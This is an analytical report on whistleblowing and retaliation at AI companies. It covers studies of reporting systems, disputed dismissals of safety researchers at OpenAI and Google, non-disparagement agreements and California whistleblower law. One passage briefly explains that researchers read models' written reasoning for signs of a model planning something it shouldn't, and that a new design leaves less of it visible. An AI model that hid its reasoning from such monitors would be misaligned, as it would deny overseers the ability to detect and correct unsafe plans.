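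Training managers to spot harassment and step in had better results. The share of white women in management rose by more than 6%, and the shares of Black and Asian-American women rose by 5%. But this training did not improve the effect of complaint procedures, so a course for managers may not fix an AI company's reporting system if staff have reason to fear it.

Studies of individuals help to explain how a procedure can do harm. The psychologist Mindy Bergman co-wrote a 2002 study of the effects of reporting. In *Written Testimony of Mindy Bergman, Associate Professor of Psychology, Texas A&M University* (2015), she summarised her research for the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the laws against discrimination at work. She said that people who had reported harassment had worse psychological well-being, and felt worse about their jobs, than those who had been harassed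 but had not reported it.

People who reported harassment benefited when the employer put things right, and were harmed further when it retaliated or played the complaint down. Each kind of response occurred about half the time. Even a good response did not make up for the harassment, and Bergman concluded that reporting was "a gamble that is not worth taking in terms of individual well-being".

People who report may have suffered worse harassment than those who don't, which could explain part of the gap. But in a later research brief, Dobbin and Kalev cite large studies that compared women with similar levels of harassment, and those who complained still ended up with worse health and careers. They also say that half of all complaints lead to retaliation, but this claim is less reliable because it is based on the roughly 80,000 complaints that the EEOC receives each year, about half of which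 include an allegation of retaliation. Employees whose company handled the matter well have little reason to go to a federal agency.

Some organisations offer a less formal route through an ombuds office outside the chain of command. Its staff listen in confidence, explain the options and let the employee decide whether anyone else is told. Dobbin and Kalev report that 13% of American companies have one. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1980s, more than 90% of the people who took a complaint to the ombuds office wanted an informal, confidential process, and 75% feared that a formal complaint would bring reprisals or rejection.

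An ombuds office would suit a junior researcher who isn't sure whether a test result is worth reporting. It is less useful once the company has to fix a model, since the fix may reveal that somebody complained. A system called Callisto helps people who fear being the only one to complain. It stores a dated complaint under seal, and the person who wrote it can learn if somebody else complains about the same individual. A similar system could help colleagues who saw the same worrying result find out about each other.

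Dobbin and Kalev themselves say that these alternatives need more research. Some of the evidence on formal procedures is positive. *The limits of using grievance procedures to combat workplace discrimination* cites research in which most US Postal Service employees were satisfied with its system, but the paper concludes that spending more on such procedures is unlikely to change discrimination outcomes much.

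### Hotlines and ethics programmes

The best evidence in favour of internal reporting comes from *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), in which Stubben and Welch analysed nearly two million reports that employees and others had made to more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. Companies with more reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits.

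Greater use of internal whistleblowing systems had a modest effect on the number of lawsuits and a larger one on settlement payments. Stubben and Welch gave figures from an earlier draft in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). A company whose use of its system was one standard deviation higher (a common measure of how much companies differ) had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, it had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

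Stubben and Welch think reports let managers deal with problems before they grow. That is plausible, but well-run companies may simply both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits. In the draft, the companies that used these systems most were more profitable, and those with weaker corporate governance used them less. The researchers allowed for related differences between companies, which makes this alternative explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

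The study measured a benefit to the company. Its data came from NAVEX Global, which sells reporting systems, and contained no names, so the researchers could not track what happened to the people who reported. A company could fix a problem, avoid a lawsuit and still sideline the person who reported it. The study does give staff some reason to think a report can achieve something, which matters to people who stay silent because they expect nobody to act.

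It is less informative about product safety. More than half of the reports (54.9%) concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, while 8.1% concerned workplace safety. Hotlines also receive only a small share of initial misconduct reports, just 5% in a 2011 American survey cited by Compliance Week.

Research on ethics programmes, the mix of codes, training, ethics officers and hotlines that many companies have, also finds that a document does little by itself. *Toward Effective Codes* (Kaptein, 2011) found that some ethics codes did harm, and that having a code explained very little of the difference in how much unethical behaviour employees saw. Adding what the code said, how often and how well the company communicated it, and whether senior and local managers made it part of their work raised the share explained to 32%.

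Kaptein (2015), in *The Effectiveness of Ethics Programs*, looked at nine possible parts of an ethics programme. Employees saw less unethical behaviour in organisations that had a programme, and less still where the programme had more parts. A reporting line was only indirectly related to better behaviour. That fits the idea that a reporting line depends on the rest of the programme, although a survey can't establish which part caused the improvement.

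Both studies measure how much misconduct employees notice. Less misconduct is good for the company and for the people it would have hurt, but this measure does not show whether reporters were safe. *From Inaction to External Whistleblowing*, a 2009 paper by Kaptein, is more relevant to reporters. In organisations with a stronger ethical culture, employees were more likely to say they would go to management or call a hotline, and less likely to say they would do nothing. However, these were intentions, and employees who are willing to report may be wrong about the risk.

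ECI says that retaliation is less common where programmes are high-quality, which would be direct evidence that programmes protect people who report. But its measure of an effective programme includes whether employees feel comfortable raising concerns. Someone who has suffered retaliation will probably say they don't, so the retaliation itself makes the programme look ineffective. The breakdown by rank also doesn't fit the claim, because top managers were more likely than non-managers to say that their organisation had an effective programme (55% against 23%) but reported far more retaliation.

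In White & Case's *2023 Global compliance risk benchmarking survey* (2023) of people who run these policies, at least 70% of respondents agreed that their organisation's measures to protect people who report misconduct were working, whatever the size of its compliance team. This figure is not directly comparable with ECI's 23% because the two surveys asked different questions.

### Retaliation that looks like ordinary management

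Much retaliation is too minor or ambiguous to look like punishment, including some of the most common forms that Americans described in ECI's 2020 survey.

| What happened after the report | Share |
|---|---|
| Other employees ignored the person or treated them differently | 24% |
| The supervisor ignored the person or treated them differently | 23% |
| A manager verbally abused the person | 22% |
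| The supervisor left the person out of decisions or work | 20% |
| The person got a poor performance review | 19% |
| The person got an unfavourable assignment | 19% |

The survey had problems in 2020, so the exact percentages are doubtful, but the list is useful because it contains things that managers and colleagues also do for other reasons.

An investigator may miss such retaliation even when it is common. Suppose that 10% of a company's staff get a poor review in a normal year, but 20 out of 100 people who raised concerns do. If the two groups are otherwise alike, retaliation accounts for about 10 of those 20 poor reviews, but nobody can tell which 10. An investigator who considers each case separately, with no other evidence, will find retaliation no more likely than an honest review and may dismiss all 20 complaints. Someone who compared the rates for the two groups would see the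 problem.

More evidence about a case would help, such as praise from the same manager a month before the report. But exclusion, such as not being sent an invitation, often leaves an employee with nothing to show an investigator. *Reject or Protect?* found that organisations are unlikely to act on a report of abuse at work when little evidence supports it, a situation it calls perhaps the most common.

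Employees also usually have to complain again before the company looks into retaliation. Someone who already worries about looking like a troublemaker has to tell the company that their manager has become colder towards them. If the company finds nothing wrong, the employee still works for the same manager and now has two complaints on record.

People other than the accused may also retaliate. Dobbin and Kalev note that people accused of harassment often tell their friends, who may take revenge for them, and that companies can't really enforce their confidentiality rules. A waitress in Ohio complained to a manager, who told her coworkers, and they then constantly made jokes at her expense. This kind of treatment is harder for a company to remedy than a demotion, which it can reverse.

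### How a better policy can look worse

A company could misjudge its own policy even with reliable figures on retaliation, because the policy changes who reports. Suppose 100 employees have concerns, 20 about minor matters and 80 about decisions by senior people. Under the old policy, only the 20 with minor concerns report them, and two of those 20 suffer retaliation, a rate of 10%.

The company then improves its protection. The risk of retaliation falls from 10% to 5% for a minor report and from 40% to 30% for a serious one, and half of the people with serious concerns now report them. Retaliation follows one of the 20 minor reports and 12 of the 40 serious ones, or 22% of all reports. Reporting is safer for everybody, but the overall retaliation rate has more than doubled because a larger share of the reports are serious. A company that frightens its staff into reporting only trivial matters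 can therefore have a very low retaliation rate.

Companies often write a new policy after a scandal, when relations between managers and staff are already bad. Anyone who compares them with companies that have had no scandal may wrongly conclude that the policy caused the bad relations. Dobbin and Kalev follow each employer over time, which accounts for constant differences between employers, such as industry, but can't fully separate the effects of a new procedure from those of a crisis that began in the same year.

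Retaliation rates among people who report also need to be compared with rates among people who don't. Human Rights Watch cites surveys in which 62% of US service members who reported unwanted sexual contact to a military authority faced retaliation as a result. *Even Staying Silent Doesn't Always Spare Sexual Assault Victims from Retaliation* (2021), an account of research by the policy institute RAND, describes retaliation against some victims who had made no official report. An official report can't have caused that retaliation, so the 62% figure may overstate how much reporting adds to the risk.

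RAND researchers, using a 2014 survey of more than 170,000 service members, suggested two reasons why reporting openly might carry more risk than telling only friends, family or someone bound to secrecy. An official report may spread the news to more people, or people who report openly may be more willing to tell their story in general, so others would have heard about it anyway. An AI company that compared its hotline users with staff who raise concerns in meetings would face the same uncertainty. If the hotline users suffered less retaliation, the hotline might have protected them, or they might have been more careful about whom they told.

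## Disputed dismissals at AI companies and the part played by confidentiality rules

Large surveys can show that people who report problems fare worse than their colleagues, but not why a company dismissed a particular person. The reason is unusually hard to establish at AI companies, because testing a model for dangers involves confidential information. A safety researcher reads unreleased test results, knows how the next model works and often discusses such things with outside experts, so almost any serious concern contains confidential material. If the company later dismisses the researcher, it can cite a breach of confidentiality, while the researcher can say the real reason was the concern. Both may be referring to the same message.

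Some safety concerns involve trade secrets, and OpenAI's Astra models are an example. Advanced models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read that text for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. In September 2026, The Information published an article about Astra, which reportedly uses a design that improves performance but leaves less of the reasoning visible to people. An employee worried about this could hardly explain why to an outsider without revealing something about the design.

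Companies have good reasons for secrecy. A rival who learns how a model works can copy it for much less than it cost to develop, and others want this information too. Weeks before OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn, the authorities arrested one of its engineers, a Saudi national, for allegedly bugging a room where executives met, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026).

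Confidentiality rules are dangerous for staff when they are vague or widely broken, because the company can then choose whom to punish. Suppose 40 researchers at a company have broken the rules by discussing their work with outsiders, and ten of them are known critics of management. The company dismisses three of the 40, all of them critics. If it had chosen the three at random, the chance of picking only critics would have been about 1.2%. Someone who reviewed only those three cases would find that each person had broken the rules, and might conclude that the company had acted fairly. They would also need to look at the other 37. Even then, the critics might have told outsiders more than the others did, which would be a legitimate reason to treat them differently.

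### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni worked on how well people can monitor advanced models, and both helped investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to audit the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

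OpenAI told the Journal that the three had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Free Press Journal summarises the newspaper's later findings about the investigation. The investigation began after the article about Astra, which OpenAI treated as a possible leak. In September, OpenAI's security team called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an outside safety group. It found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Greenblatt, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

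On 9 October, OpenAI said that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company also described a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but did not disclose its specific reasons for the dismissals (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

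The researchers had given their side the day before, in an open letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source of the Astra article. They also say they don't believe they ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Their individual explanations differ.

Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The letter describes the Hugging Face investigation as unprecedented. It says OpenAI was developing its policies during the work and that he tried to follow them as they stood at the time. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Fortune.

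Balesni was trying to get AI companies to agree on commitments to keep their models monitorable, which required talking to people outside his company. The researchers say he discussed this work with board members and top executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

Wang says the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department failed to do so. The executive's messages appeared among her own in her inbox. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

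Wang's account should be the easiest to check, because her requests and her message to the executive would probably have left dated records. But those records would be on OpenAI's systems, which she can no longer use. If she is right, her dismissal gives colleagues a reason to keep quiet about their own mistakes, since she could have closed the email and told nobody.

Some points support OpenAI's account. A company that suspects a leak can be expected to look at people who knew the secret and talked to outsiders, and disappearing messages would have made it harder to check what they had said. In their open letter, the researchers don't mention Greenblatt or Signal, so they offer only a general denial of what may be the central allegation. If OpenAI had wanted to punish criticism as such, it also had hundreds of other employees to choose from, since 394 had signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition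 the letter mentions.

However, the Journal described the three as having campaigned inside OpenAI to keep the workings of AI systems visible, so they may have annoyed management more than most petition signers did. Many people use disappearing messages just for privacy, so using them does not show that anyone revealed a secret. The three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

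OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the researchers say the company was still working out its rules for the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI could settle this part of the dispute by publishing its rules on outside contacts, with their dates. The limits on outside contact do seem to have changed that summer. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, writes that OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research in for six days after the break-in. An employee could therefore have had permission to talk to someone from Redwood one week but not the next.

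Both accounts could also be partly true. OpenAI may have found a real breach and then dismissed these three more readily than it would have dismissed employees who caused less trouble. The public evidence doesn't establish why the company dismissed them.

### What followed

Some people judged the dismissals before the researchers had spoken publicly. In Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026), published the day the news broke, a campaigner accused OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of "allegedly firing the very people hired to keep us safe". Charlie Bullock of LawAI was more cautious because he didn't know what the three had shared or with whom. He pointed out that California whistleblower law generally covers reports to the government or inside the company. He knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety groups, and thought there probably shouldn't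 be one.

Bullock's point matters to junior staff because they may take a bigger legal risk by consulting an outside safety researcher than by writing to a regulator. The researcher can seem like the safest person to ask, because they understand the subject, have no power over the employee's career and may be a friend.

On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the US House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman. They asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and asked the company to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. The questions included what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. An honest answer to the last question would begin to provide the comparison that outsiders can't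 make themselves.

Constantin also reports a part of the lawmakers' letter that has had less attention. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar did not mention these warnings. If this is accurate, the two employees did what a raising-concerns policy calls for and reached people with the power to act, but nothing was done until it was too late, which even a perfect ban on retaliation would not have changed.

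The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR or to restrict outside auditors. So far OpenAI has not ended its work with METR. In mid-November, it named METR as one of four embedded assessors, outside evaluators who have access inside the company to examine its safety work.

Their other fear, that the dismissals would frighten their former colleagues, is harder to check. Wang warned them that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next, without being told why". No survey has measured whether people at OpenAI now say less, and the three had an obvious interest in making this claim. Still, an assessor inside the company learns most from staff who talk freely, and a junior employee who has read about Korbak may prefer to leave meetings with the assessor to someone else.

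Junior staff may also remember requests to search personal phones. An engineer on an H-1B visa, alone in a room with the security team, has much less freedom to refuse than a well-known researcher who can expect to find other work if fired for refusing. The phone may hold messages to a lawyer, a journalist, or colleagues who share the concern, so a search can expose people whom the company did not suspect.

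### Earlier dismissals with two explanations

Timnit Gebru's departure from Google in December 2020 followed a dispute over the company's internal review of a research paper. Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, had co-written the paper, which covered the risks of large language models. Google required staff to submit papers for approval, and managers told her to withdraw this one or remove the names of the Google employees. She asked who had objected and why, and wrote that she would work out a leaving date if Google would not meet her conditions. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, and cited an email to colleagues in which she had criticised the company. Gebru says that she never resigned and that Google fired her.

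Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said that the paper ignored relevant research and that Google had received it only a day before the deadline, although the rules required two weeks. Gebru's colleagues replied that just under half of Google's papers went into the same review with a day's notice or less. If so, Google had regularly tolerated short notice, which makes the late submission a weak explanation for what happened. The objections to the paper's content may still have been sincere.

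Two months later, Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader. The company said she had moved confidential business documents and other employees' private data outside its systems. According to press reports, she had used automated scripts to search her messages for examples of discriminatory treatment of Gebru. The two accounts may well describe the same files. An employee who collects evidence of mistreatment may give the company a reason to dismiss her that is unrelated to the original complaint.

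OpenAI had dismissed people over alleged leaks before 2026. In April 2024, it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on keeping advanced AI safe, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. Woo and Palazzolo broke the news in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* and said it was unclear what the two had leaked.

In a podcast interview that June, Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about future safety and security measures, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing what he thought was sensitive. He also said he had earlier received a formal warning for sending board members a memo criticising OpenAI's security. When the company fired him, he said, it told him the memo was the reason it was firing him rather than giving him another warning. OpenAI denied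 that the concerns he raised internally or with the board led to his departure.

This disagreement is about the penalty as much as the offence. If the document did contain something confidential, as OpenAI believed, then Aschenbrenner had broken a rule, but that would not explain why the company chose to dismiss him for it. Explaining that would require knowing what happened to other employees who had shared similar documents. Aschenbrenner said that asking outside researchers for comments on safety ideas was normal at the time, and Korbak, Wang and Balesni said much the same about their own conduct two years later. OpenAI therefore had a warning in 2024 that its staff did not know what they were allowed to share.

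A company's stated reason for a disputed dismissal may not involve secrets. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. According to KFGO, OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male coworker because of his sex. She called the allegation "absolutely false". Confidentiality still makes this kind of dispute hard to judge, because the evidence would be in personnel files, and publishing them could harm the colleague who complained, whether or not the complaint had merit.

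In each of these cases, the employer cited a breach of conduct, and the employee or people close to them suspected a different motive. Retaliation would produce this pattern, but so could honest enforcement, because people who work on safety and ethics raise concerns as part of the job. Almost any of them dismissed for misconduct will therefore have raised a concern beforehand.

### The exit agreements

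Until 2024, OpenAI could also influence what people said after they left, through the non-disparagement clause tied to their vested equity. The journalist Kelsey Piper, who revealed the terms in Vox that May, reported that staff who signed could not tell anyone that the agreement existed. Departing staff could lose the equity, which for many was worth far more than their salary, by refusing to sign or by later breaking the agreement.

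People who had signed the exit agreement could not discuss its terms, so the public had to learn about them from people who hadn't signed. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher at OpenAI, declined to sign when he left. He believed that this meant giving up about 85% of his family's wealth, and he spoke about it publicly.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he hadn't known about the provision allowing it to do so and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents he had signed that gave OpenAI such powers. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also released them from the non-disparagement clause, unless the company had made the same promise to them, and dropped the clause from its standard exit papers.

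The threat could deter criticism even if the company never carried it out. A former employee with $1 million in vested equity who thinks there is a 5% chance of losing it faces an expected loss of $50,000 for criticising the company, more than the $36,000 in the earlier example. New graduates had less equity to lose, but the agreements still hurt them, because the people best placed to tell them how OpenAI treated staff who objected had signed.

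Employees objected to agreements of this kind in an open letter of June 2024, "A Right to Warn". Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* counts 11 signatories from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The signatories asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, to support a culture of open criticism, and not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

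The four people who still worked at OpenAI all signed the letter anonymously, as did two former employees. The only person who signed by name while still employed by a company the letter addressed worked at Google DeepMind.

Platformer complained that the group gave few details about the recklessness it alleged. That is a fair criticism of the letter as evidence, although the confidentiality agreements the group objected to would have made it risky to give details. In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers also told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements could deter staff from taking concerns to regulators, for example by making them waive financial rewards for whistleblowing. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

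Anthropic had a milder version of the problem. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic had begun removing the terms in June and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. That October, Anthropic promised in its updated Responsible Scaling Policy not to use such terms in ways that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

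These changes loosened limits on criticism but left confidentiality rules mostly as they were. Someone who leaves OpenAI can now call the company reckless, but may still not be allowed to describe the test result that led them to think so. Readers then have to take the person's word for it, and they are more likely to believe a famous researcher than a former intern. The signatories' last demand was for protection when staff reveal confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. This would have helped the intern most, but it is also the hardest demand for a company to accept, because each employee would have to judge when those routes had failed.

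### Speaking by leaving

Many people have since criticised their employers when they left. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports that at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week of February 2026, some very publicly. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, posted a two-page resignation letter with footnotes. An OpenAI researcher explained in The New York Times that she had resigned because she thought the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT could manipulate users.

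Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. By early October, David Robinson had left OpenAI, where he had led the writing of its safety reports. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports (*OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

The end of OpenAI's exit agreements may have encouraged some of this, since people leaving the company no longer risk their vested equity by speaking out. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's staff never faced that threat and public concern about AI grew a great deal in the same two years.

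A resignation is weak evidence about retaliation, because the company did not dismiss the person and may have been content for them to stay. It is better evidence of whether staff expect to be heard, since people who give up a well-paid job to make an argument in public have usually stopped believing they can win it inside the company. Robinson's judgement deserves some weight here, because the person who writes the safety reports sees how a company uses its own procedures. But "broken" is one person's summary of a culture, and we can't tell from it which procedure failed.

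Each departure also leaves fewer people at the company who might object. Kokotajlo made a related point to Fortune (2024) about the safety researchers who had left OpenAI by that August, and described a chilling effect on those who wanted to publish research about risks. A new employee on a depleted team has fewer experienced colleagues to ask whether a worrying result is normal, and may have nobody senior to raise it for them.

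Junior staff can leave in protest too, but few people will notice. If an intern decides not to come back after the summer, no newspaper will report it, and the company may never learn the reason.

### Whose cases become public

None of the people named in these disputes was an intern or a contractor. Gebru and Mitchell led a team, and Beiermeister was an executive. Korbak, Wang and Balesni had between them worked at Anthropic, led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute and helped found the evaluation company Apollo Research. Aschenbrenner was young but was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. Izmailov lost his job at the same time and for the same stated reason, but the public has heard far less about his case.

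The cases that become public can give a misleading picture of who is dismissed. Suppose companies dismiss two senior and ten junior people after they raise concerns, and journalists learn of 80% of the senior cases but only 5% of the junior ones. On average, the public will hear of 1.6 senior cases and 0.5 junior ones. About three-quarters of the known cases will then involve senior people, although five-sixths of those dismissed were junior.

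Journalists hear about the dismissals of well-known researchers because colleagues notice their absence and because these researchers have an audience of their own. A dismissed junior employee who hopes for another job in a small industry has good reason not to go to the press, especially if the company said it dismissed them for mishandling secrets. Future employers may not care who was right, and can easily choose an applicant whom no rival company has accused of leaking.

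A company can end a contractor's assignment without accusing them of anything, so there may be no dispute to report. The contractor may suspect the reason but has no statement from the company to contradict.

The public cases therefore can't show whether AI companies treat junior staff worse, or whether written policies usually fail. They do show that a ban on retaliation doesn't prevent a dismissal that the employee and some members of Congress regard as retaliation, because the employer still states the reason for the dismissal.

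The disputed dismissals also show where clearer rules would help without requiring OpenAI to tolerate leaks. The company could give every dismissed employee a written reason, which Korbak says he did not get. It could also keep the relevant messages, let the employee's lawyer see them, and ask someone outside management to check how it had treated others who did the same thing.

Korbak and colleagues also ask OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Senior staff can partly manage without such a rule. Balesni says he could talk to board members and top executives when he was unsure how far he could go. A first-year researcher who wants to send a test result to an evaluator usually has only a manager to ask, and that manager may have made the decision the result calls into question.

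## What the law adds, and how a retaliation claim is decided

A company that breaks its own ban on retaliation has not necessarily broken the law. Employment in California is at will by default under the state's Labor Code, as quoted in ALFA International's *California* (2024). A company's own ban limits its freedom to dismiss people only if the ban is part of the employment contract. California courts have sometimes found an implied promise in an employer's personnel policies, but usually not when the employee has signed a contract that makes the job at will.

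Forty-four states have a judge-made exception to at-will employment for dismissals that go against public policy, according to Whistleblowing International Network. But courts have required the worker to identify a specific statute that the employer violated, so the exception is little help to someone who reports a danger that no statute forbids.

An anti-retaliation statute gives workers a right that doesn't depend on their contract. LawAI considers section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code the most important such statute for staff at frontier AI companies, because most of these companies are headquartered in California. The section, as reproduced in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), prohibits employers from retaliating against an employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a breach of any federal, state or local law or regulation. The employee can report to a government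 agency, to someone with authority over them, or to a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

### What the worker has to prove

Wallen Lawson looked after PPG's paints in hardware stores in Southern California. He says that in 2017 his supervisor told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong shade, so that the store would have to sell it cheaply and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson complained anonymously to PPG's ethics hotline twice and told the supervisor he would not take part. PPG investigated and eventually told the supervisor to stop, but let him keep supervising Lawson and evaluating his work. Some months later, the supervisor and his boss recommended dismissing Lawson for poor performance, and PPG did.

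Lawson did often miss his sales targets, and his ratings had fallen. A federal judge applied a three-stage test from discrimination law, whose last stage required Lawson to show that PPG's stated reason was a pretext. He did not have enough evidence of that, so he lost without a trial.

In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (Kruger, 2022), the California Supreme Court held that courts should not use that test for section 1102.5 claims. The employee only has to show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the employer's decision, even if the employer also had genuine reasons. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision for legitimate, independent reasons even without the report.

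A California employee who claims retaliation doesn't have to prove that the company's explanation is false. This matters most to people who have given their employer a real reason to complain. Proof of retaliation is hard to find, and Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that almost no one can prove that OpenAI's dismissal of a senior safety executive in January was retaliation.

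### A junior researcher accused of mishandling documents

Suppose a first-year researcher works in San Francisco for a large AI developer. The company's published safety framework requires a test of each model's hacking ability before release. On 1 March she finds that nobody ran the test on the final version of a model, and she reports this by email to her manager and Compliance. On 20 March she forwards the test log to her private email account. On 10 April the company dismisses her for moving confidential documents outside its systems.

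She must first show that she made a protected disclosure. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so skipping the test may have broken state law. She needs reasonable cause to believe that it did, but she doesn't have to be right. It doesn't matter that checking tests was her job, because section 1102.5 protects reports that employees make as part of their duties. But if her email said only that the release felt rushed, the company could argue that she had expressed disagreement without reporting any breach. One sentence naming the framework and the missing test would make her case much stronger.

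She also has to show that the people who dismissed her knew or suspected that she had made the report. Her email to her manager makes this easy, but she would need other evidence if she had used an anonymous hotline. Section 1102.5 helps a little, because it also protects people whom the employer believes have made a report or are about to make one. A manager who punishes the wrong person for a report can therefore break the law too.

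Dismissal is plainly an adverse action. Section 98.6, a companion section of the Labor Code, also lists demotion, suspension and threats of dismissal, in the version that LegiScan's *Protected employee conduct* (2023) reproduces. The section covers job applicants rejected because they made a protected report, which could help an intern who applied for a permanent job. These rules are harder to apply when a manager only stops inviting someone to meetings.

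The researcher must next show a causal link between her email and her dismissal 40 days later. Under section 98.6, if the employer acts within 90 days of the protected report, the court presumes in the employee's favour until the employer rebuts the presumption. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 497* (2023) analyses the bill that introduced this rule. An employee who gets a poor annual review nine months after reporting doesn't get this presumption and needs other evidence, such as a manager's messages.

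The company will then rely on the forwarded log to justify the dismissal. Courts put no percentage on "clear and convincing", but suppose it means 75%. If the jurors think there is a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed anyone who forwarded that log, the company has not proved its defence, even though its account is more likely true than not. Under the test that the federal judge applied to Lawson, the researcher would probably have lost, because she did forward the log.

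How the company treated her colleagues could decide the case. If six of them forwarded similar files in the past year and it only warned them, the company will struggle to show that it would have dismissed her anyway. If it dismissed all six, she will probably lose, even if her manager was glad to see her leave.

Section 1102.5 does not apply to an employer's action against an employee who breaches the confidentiality of trade secrets. This exception is more dangerous for AI staff than for most workers. The company will argue that the log is a trade secret. She can reply that the absence of a test gives nobody a competitive advantage. Whistleblowing International Network similarly says that the findings of a safety process may not be trade secrets even if the process is. But a log may also reveal how the company tests its models.

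She would have been safer giving the log to a lawyer. LawAI explains that the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney, solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. This immunity would protect her from being sued or prosecuted over the disclosure, but it would not by itself stop the company from dismissing her.

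If she wins, she can get her job back, her lost wages, reasonable legal fees and a penalty of up to $10,000 from the employer. It is less clear whether she can recover her unvested shares. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) describes the American case law on them as thin and contested, and cites a recent decision, *Shah v. Skillz Inc.*, that stock options are not wages.

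The shares can matter more than any other part of the award. Suppose the $200,000 loss in the earlier cost example consists of $80,000 in pay, $100,000 in shares and $20,000 in legal fees, and that she has a 40% chance of winning. If the court awards everything except the shares, plus the full $10,000 penalty, her expected recovery is 40% of $110,000, or $44,000, and the expected cost of reporting is about $37,000. If the court also awards the shares, her expected recovery rises to $84,000 and the expected cost falls to about $28,000.

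### What SB 53 adds in California

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which GovBuddy's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places extra duties on large frontier developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

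The new protection against retaliation covers few of these companies' employees. According to FindLaw, a "covered employee" is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a death caused by loss of control of a model or harm from a catastrophic risk. A junior tester on a safety team probably qualifies. An engineer on the product team who sees the tester's results probably doesn't, and neither does a contractor, because the definition requires an employee.

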